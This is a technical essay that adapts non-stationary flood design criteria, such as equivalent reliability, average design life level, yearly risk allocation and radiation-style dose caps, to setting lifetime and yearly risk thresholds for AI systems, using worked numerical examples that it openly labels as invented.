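To keep the yearly chance of flooding at or below 0.1% from 2015 to 2064, the dike has to be 12.0 m high. This limit protects people who live behind the dike in its last and most dangerous year, but it doesn't determine the lifetime risk. A constant 0.1% per year adds up to a 4.9% chance of flooding over 50 years, but the 12.0 m dike reaches 0.1% only at the end, so its lifetime risk in the model is about 3.8%. The gap widens when risk grows faster. If the hazard of the AI system in the running example doubled every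 year and reached the 0.20% limit only in the fifth year, its lifetime risk would be 0.39%, well below the 1% target.

The choice between the two criteria matters most when risk is concentrated in a few years. Rootzén and Katz give an example about warm winters in Fort Collins, Colorado. They calculate a 10% chance that at least one winter between 2021 and 2100 will stay above 24°F throughout. The chance of such a winter is negligible in 2021 and 2.1% in 2100. To keep the chance at or below 0.2% in every year, the threshold must rise to 40°F.

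### Equivalent reliability

The design life level works only if somebody has chosen a lifetime probability, and many existing standards give only a return period. Hu, Liang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Concept of Equivalent Reliability for Estimating the Design Flood under Non-stationary Conditions*, get the missing number from the old standard. They calculate how reliable a structure would be if it met that standard under constant risk, and require the same reliability when the risk changes:

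(1 − p₁(x))(1 − p₂(x)) … (1 − p_N(x)) = (1 − 1/T)^N

The left side is the same as for the design life level. The right side is the lifetime reliability that a return period of T years implies. In *Multivariate hydrologic design methods under nonstationary conditions and application to engineering practice*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2019) credit Liang and others (2016) with first linking the two.

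Equivalent reliability lets engineers keep a familiar standard, including any faults it has. A 100-year standard allows about a 40% chance of failure over 50 years. If that risk is too high in a stable climate, a design that matches it in a changing climate is also too risky. A regulator who starts from a lifetime risk target avoids this problem, because the target gives the right side of the equation directly.

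Raillard and colleagues used this approach for the French wind farms and set the 74% chance of lasting 30 years as their target. At one point they call the 74% a probability of default, although their formula shows that it is the probability of survival. A structure designed with a 74% probability of default would be expected to fail about three times in four.

They then multiplied the probabilities for every month of the 30 years and found the wave height at which the product was 74%. Monthly records provided twelve times as much data as yearly maxima, which narrowed the uncertainty at most sites. In the English Channel, the design wave height was 7.4 m for the climate of 1985–2014. For 2081–2100, it was 8.0 m with low emissions and 8.2 m with high emissions. These heights are averages for the highest third of the waves, so individual waves can be taller.

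The results were much less certain in the Mediterranean, where the eight climate models differed by around 10 m, than in the Atlantic and the Channel, where they differed by at most 3 m. Equivalent reliability held every site to the same 74% target, but it did not make the waves easier to predict.

### Average design life level

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *On the applicability of the expected waiting time method in nonstationary flood design*, describe another criterion, which some of them had proposed in 2017. It requires the average yearly probability during the service life to equal the old standard's yearly probability:

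(p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + p_N(x)) / N = 1/T

They call x the average design life level. Unlike Parey's criterion, this one sums only over the years of service. It is also simple to explain, since most people understand an average more easily than a product of probabilities.

For small risks, setting the average yearly probability gives nearly the same answer as equivalent reliability. If the running example's average is set at 0.2008% and the probability doubles every year, the lifetime risk is 1.0008% instead of exactly 1%. The two criteria give different answers when yearly probabilities are large. For example, a system with a 50% risk in each of two years has a 25% chance of surviving both, while a system with no risk in the first year and certain failure in the second has the same average risk but no chance of surviving both.

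Olsen and colleagues warned that a project's risk in some future year could greatly exceed its lifetime average. For example, if the hazard doubles each year for five years, the fifth year's hazard is 2.6 times the average. Equivalent reliability has the same weakness as a limit on the average, because both restrict only the lifetime result.

### The methods compared on Chinese rivers

Yan and colleagues tested four of the criteria on flood records from the Pearl River and Weihe River basins. They looked closely at six of the 25 gauging stations in their data, three where floods were increasing over time and three where they were decreasing. At two of the six, they calculated design floods for a structure in service from 2015 to 2064.

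Floods were rising at Dahuangjiangkou, in the Pearl River basin. For return periods between 50 and 100 years, the expected waiting time gave the largest design flood, followed by the expected number of exceedances. Equivalent reliability and the average design life level gave smaller, nearly equal floods with narrower margins of error. At a 100-year return period, the expected number of exceedances includes the 50 years after the structure's retirement, and the expected waiting time extends further still. Both therefore include years when flood risk is higher than at any time in the structure's life, which would explain their larger design floods.

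Floods were declining at Huaxian, on the Weihe. All four criteria gave smaller design floods there than the constant-risk method, and the expected waiting time gave the smallest. A builder who used the expected waiting time there would be counting on safer years that come after the end of the structure's life.

The waiting time was also hard to calculate when flood risk was falling. In more than half of the cases with a downward trend, Yan and colleagues had to extend the forecast beyond 10 million years before the answer settled. The waiting time may be infinite, because if the danger shrinks fast enough, the flood may never come. The same is true of an AI system with rapidly improving safeguards. If its hazard started at 0.00201 and shrank by 28% a year, the total for all future years would be about 0.007. The harm would then have a 99% chance of never occurring, and the average wait would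 be infinite.

Yan and colleagues recommend equivalent reliability and the average design life level because both use the structure's actual service life and still start from a return period, which engineers know well. Their comparison shows how the criteria differ in practice, but the right choice depends on what the standard was for. If its purpose was to keep one harm from happening during a stated period, equivalent reliability follows directly from that purpose.

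### An AI system whose losses grow

The trends in these examples are mild. In Rootzén and Katz's model, the yearly chance of a flood above 11.5 m grows by about two thirds over 50 years, while the hazard in the running example grows sixteenfold from the first year to the fifth. The choice of criterion therefore matters far more for AI. The calculation below applies equivalent reliability to an invented AI system. Its formulas come from flood and structural engineering, but no engineer or regulator has published or adopted its numbers.

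Suppose an AI system causes 100 incidents in its first year that each cost somebody more than $10,000, and the number doubles every year. A company, insurer or government wants to know how large a single loss to prepare for if it accepts a 1% chance of at least one larger loss in the next five years.

The answer depends on how quickly large losses become rare. In this example, losses follow a Pareto tail, which means that the probability of exceeding a given size falls as a power of that size:

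probability that a loss exceeds x = (10,000 / x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index. At an index of 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, so one incident in 100 costs more than $1 million. At an index of 2, losses ten times as large are a hundred times as rare, so only one incident in 10,000 costs that much. Read and Vogel use a closely related distribution, the generalized Pareto, which researchers have applied to floods, wildfires and earthquakes.

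The first step is to find the reliability of a constant-risk system that meets the standard. If the standard allows a 0.2008% yearly probability of a loss above the harm threshold, or a return period of 498 years, the system has a 99% chance of going five years without such a loss.

The second step is to forecast the number of incidents in each year. If there are 100 in the first year and the number doubles every year, the five-year total is 3,100. With no growth, it would be 500.

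The third step is to work out how many of those incidents will probably exceed x. Pandey gives a general formula for the largest event when the frequency of events changes over time. If incidents are independent and the distribution of losses stays the same, it reduces to:

probability that no loss exceeds x = exp(−3,100 × (10,000 / x)^α)

The last step is to set this probability equal to 99% and solve for x. Since −ln 0.99 is 0.01005, the answer is:

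x = 10,000 × (3,100 / 0.01005)^(1/α)

| Tail index | Loss to prepare for with 100 incidents every year | Loss to prepare for with incidents doubling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 billion | $3.1 billion | 6.2 |
| 2 | $2.2 million | $5.6 million | 2.5 |

The growing system has 6.2 times as many incidents over five years as the constant-risk system. At a tail index of 1, the loss to prepare for is also 6.2 times as large. At an index of 2, it is about 2.5 times as large (the square root of 6.2), because very large losses are so rare that the extra incidents add few of them.

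A company that ignored the growth would prepare for a loss of $0.5 billion. Its chance of a larger loss would then be 0.20% in the first year and 6.0% over five years. These numbers match the running example, which is a special case where the stated harm is a single loss above $0.5 billion.

The loss to prepare for depends even more on the tail index than on the growth in risk. Changing the index from 1 to 2 reduces that loss from $3.1 billion to $5.6 million, a factor of more than 500. An analyst who has seen only a few hundred incidents, nearly all of them small, may have trouble distinguishing an index of 1 from an index of 2. An index of 1 also implies an infinite average loss, so the real tail must eventually fall off faster. If it starts to do so below $3.1 billion, that figure is too high.

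The example assumes that only the number of incidents grows. If losses became 6.2 times as large while their number stayed constant, the loss to prepare for would also become 6.2 times as large, whatever the tail index. Pandey found a similar contrast for structures under extreme weather. Raising the frequency of loads by 50% to 100% over 50 years had a modest effect on the probability of failure, while raising their intensity by 20% to 40% had a large one. An AI regulator who only counts incidents could therefore miss growth in the size of losses, which is more dangerous than growth in their number.

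### What the other criteria would give

For the same losses, with a tail index of 1 and the same 498-year standard, the criteria differ widely when growth is fast.

| Criterion | Years in the calculation | Loss to prepare for |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, ignoring growth | The first year, repeated | $0.5 billion |
| Design life level, with R set at 1% | Five years of service | $3.1 billion |
| Equivalent reliability | Five years of service | $3.1 billion |
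| Average design life level | Five years of service | $3.1 billion |
| Worst-year limit | The fifth year | $8.0 billion |
| Expected number of exceedances | 498 years | About $10^156 |
| Expected waiting time | All future years | About $10^156 |

The last two results are meaningless because they exceed all the money in the world. They come from continuing the doubling for about five centuries, which both criteria require when the return period is 498 years. Such a forecast is implausible, but an analyst who stopped the growth earlier would have to choose a date long after the system had retired, and that choice would largely determine the results.

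The worst-year limit is usable but strict. Preparing for $8.0 billion from the start would reduce the five-year chance of a larger loss to 0.39%.

### When one incident leads to another

Equivalent reliability still depends on the assumption that incidents are independent. But one AI incident may well cause others, for example when a criminal publishes a working method and other people copy it.

Pandey studied this kind of dependence with a model in which each event makes further events more likely, and applied it to simulated heavy rain in Toronto from 2020 to 2100. A constant rate would produce 73 heavy-rain events over that period. The rising frequency increased the total to 92, and dependence between events increased it to 132. The dependence, which he describes as modest, added about twice as many events as the rising frequency did.

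If copying had the same effect on the AI system's incidents and the forecast of 3,100 left it out, the true total would be about 4,400. At a tail index of 1, the loss to prepare for would then be about $4.4 billion instead of $3.1 billion. A forecast based on the observed total may already include the copies, so adding them again could count them twice.

### Correcting a system already in use

Hu and colleagues also meant their method for existing structures whose original design no longer suits the river. An AI company might be in the same position after discovering unexpected growth in its system's risk.

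Suppose the company prepared for a loss of $0.5 billion and notices only at the end of the second year that incidents are doubling each year. The first two years had 300 incidents, which used up 60% of the five-year allowance, and another 2,800 are expected in the remaining three years. To keep its original promise of 99% reliability over all five years, the company would have to prepare for a loss of about $7.0 billion, more than twice what it would have needed if it had planned for growth from the start.

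A regulator who intends to hold developers to a lifetime risk target should count the risk taken in the first two years, even though that risk is over and no larger loss occurred. If the regulator asks only that the remaining three years be as safe as three years at constant risk, the figure falls to $4.6 billion. This is more lenient and rewards the company for having overlooked the growth in risk.

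### Why AI is not a dike

Every flood criterion produces a level x because a dike builder chooses the dike's height and treats the river as fixed. An AI developer, by contrast, can change the hazard itself by limiting access, adding safeguards, delaying a stronger model or switching the system off.

People change rivers too, so the contrast isn't absolute. Jiang and colleagues studied the Xijiang, where cities built levees that kept water in the channel and off the flood plain, which increased the river's floods. Reservoirs also altered the floods. The researchers therefore linked the flood distribution to urban population and reservoir capacity rather than to time alone. Even so, a dike builder downstream usually cannot order a city to take down its levees, while an AI developer decides most of these things for its own system.

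Dams are a closer comparison than dikes, because a company can increase its insurance every year much more easily than a town can raise its dike. Rootzén and Katz suggest a "constant risk plot" for dangers that people manage over time, such as the water level in a dam. The plot fixes the yearly probability and shows how the corresponding level changes from year to year. In the AI example, with a tail index of 1 and a yearly probability of 0.20%, the loss to prepare for would be $0.5 billion in the first year, then $1 billion, $2 billion, $4 billion and $8 billion. The chance of exceeding the level in at least one of the five years would still be 1%.

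Preparation also prevents less harm from AI than from floods. A dike 11.5 m high keeps the town dry when the water reaches 11.4 m. A company that has set aside $3.1 billion can pay for $3 billion in damage caused by its system, but the damage has still happened. Money cannot undo deaths, and for a harm such as the permanent loss of human control over AI, there may be no level of preparation to solve for.

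For severe harm, it therefore makes more sense to fix the level of harm and solve the same equation for the hazard. Let p be the yearly probability that the standard allows for a constant-risk system. The permitted hazards must satisfy:

h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N = −N × ln(1 − p)

With p at 0.2008% and N at five years, the right side is 0.01005, the cumulative hazard that corresponds to a 1% lifetime risk. If the developer expects the hazard to double every year, the first year's hazard can be at most 0.01005/31, or about 0.032%. That is less than a sixth of the 0.20% allowed each year when risk is constant.

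Unlike a flood engineer, an AI developer both controls the hazard and benefits from a low forecast of its growth. Suppose the developer tells the regulator that the hazard will grow by a factor of 1.5 each year instead of two. The permitted first-year hazard rises from 0.032% to 0.076%. If the hazard then doubles every year, the lifetime risk is 2.3%, more than twice the target. The regulator would need to make the forecast binding, so that a developer whose hazard grows faster than promised has to reduce it or restrict the system.

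## Dividing the lifetime target among the years

Equivalent reliability limits only the sum of the yearly hazards, which is 0.01005, or about 1%, in the running example. A developer could take a fifth of that risk each year or nearly all of it in the last year. A regulator who wants yearly thresholds therefore needs another rule for dividing the total among the years.

### Four rules for dividing the total

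The simplest rule is to divide the total equally among the years, which gives a threshold of 0.20% a year in the running example. This requires no forecast. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021), a paper on steering vehicles past obstacles, calls equal division simple "although generally conservative", meaning it usually leaves some of the permitted risk unused.

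A regulator can also give each year a share in proportion to its forecast hazard. Let H be the total (0.01005 here) and u₁, u₂, …, u_N the unmitigated hazards, which are what the yearly hazards would be without further safeguards. The threshold for year t is:

threshold for year t = H × u_t / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N)

The same formula works with exposure instead of hazard. A year with twice as many queries then gets twice the threshold, so the permitted risk per query is the same every year.

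The fourth rule keeps the lifetime total and adds a cap on the worst single year. It combines two limits that Rootzén and Katz treated as alternatives. Many schedules can satisfy both limits, so the developer still has some choice about when to take the risk.

The table applies each rule to the running example, in which the unmitigated hazard starts at 0.20% and doubles every year. For the exposure rule, usage grows by 50% each year. The last rule here caps each year at 0.30% and divides the rest of the lifetime target among the years below the cap, in proportion to their forecast hazards.

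| Year | Unmitigated hazard | Equal | Proportional to hazard | Proportional to exposure | Total with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.032% | 0.076% | 0.058% |
| 2 | 0.40% | 0.20% | 0.065% | 0.11% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.80% | 0.20% | 0.13% | 0.17% | 0.23% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.20% | 0.26% | 0.26% | 0.30% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 0.20% | 0.52% | 0.39% | 0.30% |

If each year's risk stays within its threshold, the lifetime risk is at most the sum of the thresholds, even if the years are not independent. This follows from Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the yearly probabilities add up to 1%, the lifetime probability is at most 1%, even when the same hidden flaw affects every year. Control engineers rely on this when they limit the risk of a whole journey. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous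 Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares the total risk to a limited resource that a planner divides among the steps.

### What the safeguards would have to achieve

To meet a threshold, the developer has to cut the unmitigated hazard by some factor. The four rules require very different cuts in the first and last years.

| Year | Equal | Proportional to hazard | Proportional to exposure | Total with a cap |
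|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 16 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 11 |

With equal thresholds, the developer can launch without further safeguards but must then double the strength of its safeguards every year. If the thresholds are proportional to hazard, the developer must cut harm 6.2-fold at launch but doesn't have to improve its safeguards after that.

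Which schedule is feasible depends on how safeguards develop. Suppose a developer's safeguards cut the hazard by a factor of two in the first year, and that factor doubles each year. The remaining hazard then stays at 0.10% a year, and the lifetime risk is 0.50%, half the target. The system meets the equal thresholds every year but fails the proportional ones in the first two years, when its safeguards cut the hazard by factors of only two and four instead of the required 6.2.

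A second developer might start with a sevenfold cut and never improve on it. That system has a lifetime risk of 0.89%, also within the target. It meets the proportional schedule every year but fails the equal thresholds from the fourth year on. Either schedule can therefore rule out a system that would meet the lifetime target, so a regulator who imposes one schedule on every developer will sometimes block a system without improving lifetime safety.

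A developer without strong early safeguards can also meet the proportional schedule by limiting use. Serving about 16% of the first year's demand would cut the hazard 6.2-fold if the risk per use stayed the same. In practice this would be a staged release, starting with a small group of customers and adding more as safeguards improve. The reduction would be smaller if the first customers were the most likely to misuse the system.

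Limiting use in the fifth year would sacrifice much more benefit. If safeguards had reached only an eightfold cut by then, equal thresholds would force the developer to turn away half of all use, when five times as many people wanted the system as in the first year. Defenders of late-loaded schedules, which allow more risk in later years, can fairly object that equal thresholds may block people from using the system when it would help them most. But without limits on use, the hazard in that year alone would be 0.40%, which is 40% of the lifetime allowance. The developer can justify that only if it took less risk in earlier years.

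The proportional schedule also reserves allowance for years in which the system may no longer be in use. Developers replace many models long before five years have passed. If this one were retired after three years, it would have used only 0.23% of the permitted 1%, and its early customers would have gone without the system because the schedule reserved the rest for a fourth and fifth year in which it was not used.

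### When the forecast is wrong

If a regulator could measure the hazard and enforce every threshold, each schedule would keep the lifetime risk to 1%, no matter how wrong the forecast was. A bad forecast would only make the thresholds harder or easier to meet. In practice, developers plan safeguards in advance and learn about forecast errors late.

Suppose the developer plans for the hazard to double every year, but it triples and nobody notices. The lifetime risk is then 3.8% with the cuts planned for the proportional schedule, 3.2% with those for the capped schedule, and 2.6% with those for equal thresholds. Equal thresholds give the lowest risk because the strongest safeguards are in place when the unexpected growth is largest.

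The proportional schedule does better when people discover the error in time to act. Suppose the true hazard has been twice the estimate from the start, and the regulator finds out at the end of the third year. Under equal thresholds, the accumulated risk is already about 1.2%, so the system has missed the lifetime target. Under the proportional schedule, it is about 0.45%, and the developer could still meet the target by cutting the planned hazards for the last two years by a further factor of 2.8, or by withdrawing the system.

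A late-loaded schedule is therefore safer if the regulator reviews the risk regularly and has the power to stop the system. Without that power, more than half of the lifetime risk depends on the forecast for the fifth year, which is the least certain of the five. The developer's financial interest is also likely to be greatest by then, because the system has more customers than in any earlier year.

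Equal thresholds have the advantage of not depending on a forecast. Under the proportional rule, a developer can gain from a high forecast of growth as well as from a low one. Predicting that the hazard will triple every year would leave the total at 1% but raise the fifth year's share of it from 52% to 67%. A cap limits how much a developer can gain this way.

### Letting cost decide

Engineers who plan routes for robots and spacecraft have studied this problem most closely. They too start with one limit on the risk of failure over a whole mission and have to divide it among many moments. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) gives the example of a racing driver who accepts a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall during the race. A good driver varies the distance from the wall, going close at the corners, where a little risk saves a lot of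 time, and staying well clear on the straights, where the same risk saves none.

Iterative risk allocation begins by dividing the permitted risk equally among the steps. A planner then finds the best route within those limits. On some steps the route stays well clear of the danger, so its actual risk is below the limit. The algorithm lowers those limits part of the way towards the actual risk and divides the freed risk equally among the steps where the limit constrains the route. It then plans the route again and repeats the process until the improvement is negligible.

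Ono and Williams tested their method in a simulation of an underwater vehicle that had to stay as close as possible to the floor of Monterey Bay, with at most a 5% chance of a collision. The vehicle's average height above the seabed was 55.2 m, with a 3.7% chance of a collision. An older method, ellipsoidal relaxation, kept the vehicle at 99.3 m with almost no chance of a collision. Ono and Williams attribute the older method's wide margin to equal division of the risk. But that method also relies on a very cautious approximation, so the comparison overstates the effect of equal division.

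Ono and Williams ran the algorithm on 237 random problems in a second paper that year, *Iterative Risk Allocation*. They could not prove that it always finds the best division, but on average it found slightly better plans in a third of a second than a standard optimisation method found in about half a minute.

Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020) provide a cleaner test in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*. They simulated one spacecraft docking with another and allowed a 3% chance that it would stray outside a safe corridor. The actual chance was 1.23% when they divided the risk equally and 2.998% when they allocated it iteratively. Equal division left more than half of the permitted risk unused because the spacecraft was never near some of the corridor's sides.

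That unused risk is a safety margin, though an engineer who trusts the model would consider it waste. A plan that uses 2.998% of a permitted 3% has almost no margin left. In the docking test, the benefit was modest, since the quantity the planner was minimising fell only slightly. Hazard estimates for AI could be wrong by a factor of ten, so a regulator should hesitate to give up a margin for a small gain.

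Even so, the method helps explain when each division rule makes sense. In planning problems that included landings on Mars and the Moon, Ono later turned the limit on total risk into a price per unit of risk that is the same at every step. The planner searches for the price at which the total risk just meets the limit. In the cheapest plan, lowering the risk slightly costs the same at every step, because otherwise the planner could save money by allowing more risk at one step and less at another.

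The same reasoning works for yearly thresholds on an AI system, here with invented costs. Suppose that each halving of the hazard in year t costs k_t, and that the developer must pay again every year, for example for staff who review suspicious use. The cost of a small further cut is then proportional to k_t divided by the year's hazard. Making it the same in every year gives:

threshold for year t = H × k_t / (k₁ + k₂ + … + k_N)

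If halving the hazard costs the same every year, equal thresholds are the cheapest. They require 10 halvings over the five years (none in the first year, then one, two, three and four), while thresholds proportional to the forecast hazard require 2.6 every year, or 13.2 in all. If the cost of a halving grows with use, because each additional query needs checking, the cheapest thresholds are proportional to exposure. Thresholds proportional to the forecast hazard are cheapest only if the cost of a halving doubles every year, as the hazard does. If safeguards get cheaper over time, the cheapest thresholds are tighter in later years.

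The answer changes when safeguards keep working in later years. Suppose a developer can pay once for research that halves the hazard in every later year. Under equal thresholds, the developer needs four such halvings by the fifth year. Under the proportional schedule, the developer needs only 2.6, the fewest possible under any schedule that meets the target, but must pay for all of them before launch. Real safeguards combine lasting research with yearly running costs, so cost alone does not clearly favour either schedule.

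Cost-based division also relies on figures that the developer knows and the regulator does not, so a developer who wants a looser threshold in some year only has to claim that safeguards will be expensive then. Most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would harm have no share in the money saved by loosening the threshold.

### A total and a yearly cap for radiation workers

Radiation protection has used a two-part rule for decades. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body that advises regulators, recommends that workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over defined five-year periods, and no more than 50 in any single year (ICRPaedia, *Dose limits*). The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that reflects the harm the dose is likely to do. Under this rule, a worker may receive up to 100 millisieverts over five years, with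 at most half of that in any one year.

The ICRP derived its yearly dose limit for workers from a lifetime figure, as yearly thresholds for these AI systems must be. According to the Health Physics Society's *What is the basis for the ICRP limit*, the commission compared several doses over a full working life. For each, it looked at the probability of death, the years of life lost and how the risk was spread over a worker's life. It judged a lifetime dose of about 1,000 millisieverts to be just tolerable, which comes to 20 millisieverts a year over 50 years of work. For flexibility, it allowed up to 50 millisieverts in a single year.

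*The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) keeps the 1990 limits and describes most national regulations as following the 1990 recommendations. The United States is an exception. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), it had just finished a long revision of its own rules in 1990 and did not want to reopen them.

Averaging suits harms such as cancer, because the ICRP assumes that every dose adds some risk, however small. Other injuries, including some kinds of tissue damage, appear only above a certain dose. For the skin, the ICRP therefore sets a yearly limit of 500 millisieverts with no averaging. An AI regulator might likewise refuse to average a harm that society can absorb in small amounts but not all at once. If emergency services could cope with one major cyberattack a year but not three, a low five-year average would not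 help them in a year with three.

The radiation rule allows the worst year to be up to 2.5 times the average. In the running example, the same ratio would cap any year at 0.50%, which is half the lifetime total. The proportional schedule, with 0.52% in the fifth year, would slightly exceed this cap. If the hazard grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, the last year would take 38% of the total, well under the cap. If it tripled every year, the last year would take 67%, well over it. The cap would therefore allow a schedule that rises with moderate growth in the hazard, but would rule out one that puts more than half the risk in the final year.

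Some national rules apply the average dose limit to any five consecutive years, like a rolling lifetime target, so two years at 50 millisieverts would use up the whole five-year allowance.

Regulators also require employers to keep reducing doses that are already below the limit, according to *Principles of Radiological Protection* from Japan's Ministry of the Environment. A similar duty would stop AI developers from using a fifth-year allowance of 0.52% as a reason to delay safeguards that could achieve 0.30%.

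The precedent has one serious weakness, which is that no instrument can measure an AI system's hazard. A radiation worker can wear a badge that records the dose, so an employer knows when the worker is close to the limit. For an AI system, both the cap and the total would rest on estimates.

### Years without an event

A system uses its risk allowance for a year by running, whether or not anything goes wrong, just as a driver who gets home safely after speeding has still taken the risk. After three years without a catastrophe, a developer may argue that the system has proved itself and that the unused risk should be available for later years, but this confuses the risk taken with its result.

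Under the proportional schedule, the first three years contain 7/31 of the summed hazard. The other 24/31 falls in the last two years, and completing the first three safely does not reduce it. After three safe years, the probability of catastrophe in the remaining two is 0.78%, which is lower than the original 1% only because three of the five years are over.

If the regulator accepts the developer's argument and restores the full 1% for the last two years, the lifetime risk, calculated from the start, rises to 1.2%. Under equal thresholds it rises to 1.6%, because the first three years carry more risk. If the regulator did this after every safe period, it would never enforce the target, because it would stop only developers whose systems had already caused the catastrophe.

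Safe years provide some evidence about the hazard, but very little when the hazard is small. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that the developer's estimates are right and that the true hazards are ten times higher. Under the proportional schedule, the chance of three safe years is 99.8% if the estimates are right and 97.8% if the hazards are ten times higher. After three safe years, the regulator should raise the probability that the estimates are right from 50% to only 50.5%.

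A developer may have a better claim to carry allowance forward when the hazard itself was below the threshold. If the threshold was 0.20% and so few people used the system that the hazard was 0.10%, the developer took less risk, and moving the other 0.10% to a later year keeps the lifetime total at 1%. The regulator would need evidence of the lower hazard, such as usage records, and not just the absence of a catastrophe. It would also need to cap the amount carried forward, since otherwise a developer could save four years of allowance and use it all in the fifth.

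Past results do matter for some other kinds of limit. Fleming and Cannon's *Time-Average Constraints in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* limits the average number of violations over a period and lets the controller respond to past violations. For example, if a heating system may leave a room too cold for at most five hours a week, and the room hasn't been too cold yet this week, all five hours are still available. This makes sense when violations are minor and people can tolerate a few, but a lifetime target for a catastrophe has no acceptable number of events to average.

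### Fairness between years

The proportional schedule permits sixteen times as much risk in the fifth year as in the first. Part of this increase reflects greater use. If use grows by half each year, it is about five times as high in the fifth year as in the first, so the permitted risk per use is about three times as high. With equal thresholds, the permitted risk per use falls to about a fifth of its first-year level. Thresholds proportional to use keep it constant, which seems fair if each use brings roughly the same benefit.

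But AI systems also endanger people who don't use them. An engineered pandemic would kill people who had never opened a chatbot, and the risk they face in a given year is the total risk for that year, regardless of how many queries other people sent. Equal yearly thresholds give these bystanders the same limit on their risk every year. The mathematics of reliability cannot determine whether fairness means equal risk for the public each year or equal risk for each unit of benefit, so a regulator has to decide.

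Radiation limits largely avoid this problem because the average applies to one person. A worker who receives 50 millisieverts this year must receive less in other years, so the same person bears the high dose and benefits from the low ones.

With a five-year target for an AI system, nearly everyone alive in the fifth year was also alive in the first, and each of them faces the same 1% total under any schedule. The objection that late-loaded schedules burden later users is therefore fairly weak, except on behalf of people who start to depend on the system late.

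The case for capping risk in the worst year is much stronger for longer periods. If the hazard grew by 5% a year for 50 years, a proportional schedule would put 42% of the total risk into the last ten years, compared with 20% under equal thresholds. Many of the people exposed in that last decade would not have been born when the regulator chose the schedule. They would also bear the consequences of any safeguards earlier developers had put off, so the cap would matter more to them than to anyone who took part in the decision.

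## From rare catastrophes to yearly incident thresholds

However a regulator divides the lifetime target, someone has to check each year whether the system stayed within that year's share. A year without a catastrophe doesn't show that it did, because even a system whose risk is far above a 0.2% threshold would probably get through the year without one. Less severe incidents happen often enough to count, so the regulator can use a yearly limit on them in place of the catastrophe threshold if it knows how often they lead to catastrophe.

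### How long it takes to verify 0.2% by waiting

Suppose systems with a yearly catastrophe probability p run for n system-years, which could mean one system for n years or many similar systems for fewer. As with any constant risk, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is about e^(−np) when p is small. To show with 95% confidence that the probability is below p, an observer needs a clean record so long that a system at p would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it:

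e^(−np) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a yearly probability of 0.2%, it requires about 1,500 system-years without an incident. Five incident-free years from a single system show only that its hazard is below about 0.6 a year, which is 300 times the threshold.

A hundred similar systems could build up 1,500 system-years in 15 years, but those years could be pooled only if every system had the same hazard and it never changed. If the systems shared a flaw, the regulator would learn little more from a hundred clean records than from one.

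The test would also reject most systems that comply. A system exactly at the 0.2% threshold has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, a system would need a hazard about 28 times lower. A system that failed would already have caused the catastrophe the threshold was supposed to prevent.

### The escalation share

The escalation share is the fraction of countable incidents that turn into the severe harm. If every catastrophe begins as a countable incident, and each incident has the same independent chance of escalating, then:

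hazard = incidents per year × escalation share

Dividing the permitted hazard by the share gives the incident threshold:

incident threshold = permitted hazard / escalation share

Suppose one in 1,000 serious incidents escalates. A permitted hazard of 0.2% a year then allows 0.002 / 0.001 = 2 serious incidents a year. These numbers are invented, as in the running example.

The escalation share will probably change over time. An error by a chatbot that only answers questions usually ends with a wrong answer, while the same error by an agent with access to a bank's payment system could spread before anyone noticed. If growing capability doubles the escalation share every year, the incident threshold halves every year, even though the catastrophe threshold stays at 0.2%.

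| Year | Escalation share | Incident threshold | Chance of no incidents at the threshold rate | Chance of no incidents at twice that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2 | 14% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.5 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.25 | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.125 | 88% | 78% |

If a developer had exactly two incidents every year, the hazard would still double each year and the lifetime risk would reach 6.0%, the same as in the running example, even though the system would seem to be under control.

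Once the threshold falls below one incident per year, a yearly count can't test compliance. A threshold of 0.125 allows an average of one incident every eight years, so even one incident puts that year's count at eight times the limit, while a year with none is almost no evidence of compliance. In the fifth year, a system at twice the permitted rate would still have a 78% chance of no incidents.

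A regulator can avoid this problem by counting a more common type of incident. If one in 100,000 minor incidents escalates to a catastrophe in the first year, the threshold for minor incidents is 200 that year, and it is still 12.5 after the share that escalates has doubled four times. But there are more steps between a minor incident and a catastrophe, and the chance of escalation is harder to estimate.

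### Estimating the share

The rule of three applies to the escalation share too. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 incidents escalate requires observing about 3,000 incidents with no escalation. At two incidents a year, that takes 1,500 years, the same time as verifying the catastrophe threshold directly. Counting incidents therefore helps only if there is other evidence about the share.

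The distribution of losses is one source of evidence for the escalation share. If the stated harm is a loss above some amount, the share is the probability that an incident's loss exceeds that amount. With the Pareto tail used earlier for incidents with losses above $10,000, one incident in 1,000 causes a loss above $10 million if the tail index is 1, but only one in a million does if it is 2. The yearly incident threshold would be 2 in the first case and 2,000 in the second.

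There are too few recorded AI losses to determine the index. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes using a "lookalike" distribution from a similar process with a longer record. For a warehouse that replaces its picking machines with AI-driven robots, an analyst could start with the known distribution for the older machines. With a small probability ε, the analyst would instead draw the outcome from a much heavier-tailed distribution, to represent failures that only AI might cause. Another version starts with the old distribution alone and refits it as data from the AI system arrive.

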